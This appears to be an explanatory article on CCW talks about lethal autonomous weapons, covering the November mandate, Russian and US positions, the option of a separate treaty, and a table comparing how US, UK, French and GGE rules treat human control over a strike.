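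| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him about closed meetings. According to those delegates, the Russian delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and it also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". In his headline, Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally. He gives much more detail about Russia in his account of the last night, but he writes that both countries had gradually weakened the text during the week.

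Under the final wording, the GGE has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews reports that the instrument could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for an instrument to be negotiated.

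Both descriptions are fair. In November, states agreed for the first time in the CCW to write an instrument on these weapons. Before that, they had agreed only to discuss what one might contain. But they haven't decided whether it will be binding, and because they dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, its contents are undecided too. Russia, the United States or any other party could accept two years of drafting and then refuse to make the result binding.

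The alternative is a treaty outside the CCW. In March, the GGE's chair told Reuters that some countries might pursue one if the talks failed, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Løvold thinks serious states now have to pursue one. They could write stricter rules because no opponent could veto them. But the United States and Russia, whose forces are among the most likely to use these weapons, would probably not take part. The treaty would then restrain those forces only through its example and the pressure it put on allies and suppliers.

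### Which version each rule embodies

The table applies each rule to the three officers who might destroy the truck.

| Rule | Officer who picks the truck | Officer who sends the weapon | Officer who accepts the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | May fire a semi-autonomous missile without a senior review of the weapon | May launch once senior officials have approved that type of weapon | May fire, and the directive does not regulate the software |
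| UK policy of 2022 | May fire | May launch if setting the limits is enough involvement in that context | May fire if her involvement suits the context |
| French policy | May fire | Depends on whether France calls the weapon partially autonomous | May fire, since a person is in the loop |
| GGE text of September 2026 | Falls outside the text if the missile can strike only chosen targets | May launch if control and human judgement make the attack lawful | Falls outside the text, since the software is not a weapon |

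All these officers must still obey the laws of war. The American directive follows the version in which a person chooses a class of targets, with limits that the commander sets and an extra check on the weapon itself. The GGE's text follows the same version in looser wording. British policy could fit any of the three versions, because under it the context determines how much human involvement is enough. French policy comes closest to requiring a person's decision before each strike, but its category of partially autonomous weapons makes it hard to tell how close.

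None of these rules requires a person to pick each target. Instead, the American directive and the GGE's text exempt weapons from extra rules if a person picks each target.

Approval of proposed targets gets the least attention. The GGE's description covers only weapons, so it leaves out decision-support software such as Maven. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the scope of the talks was "very narrow" for this reason. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of simply approving the machine's recommendations. The GGE could spend its two years on autonomous weapons and produce a binding protocol without addressing that question.
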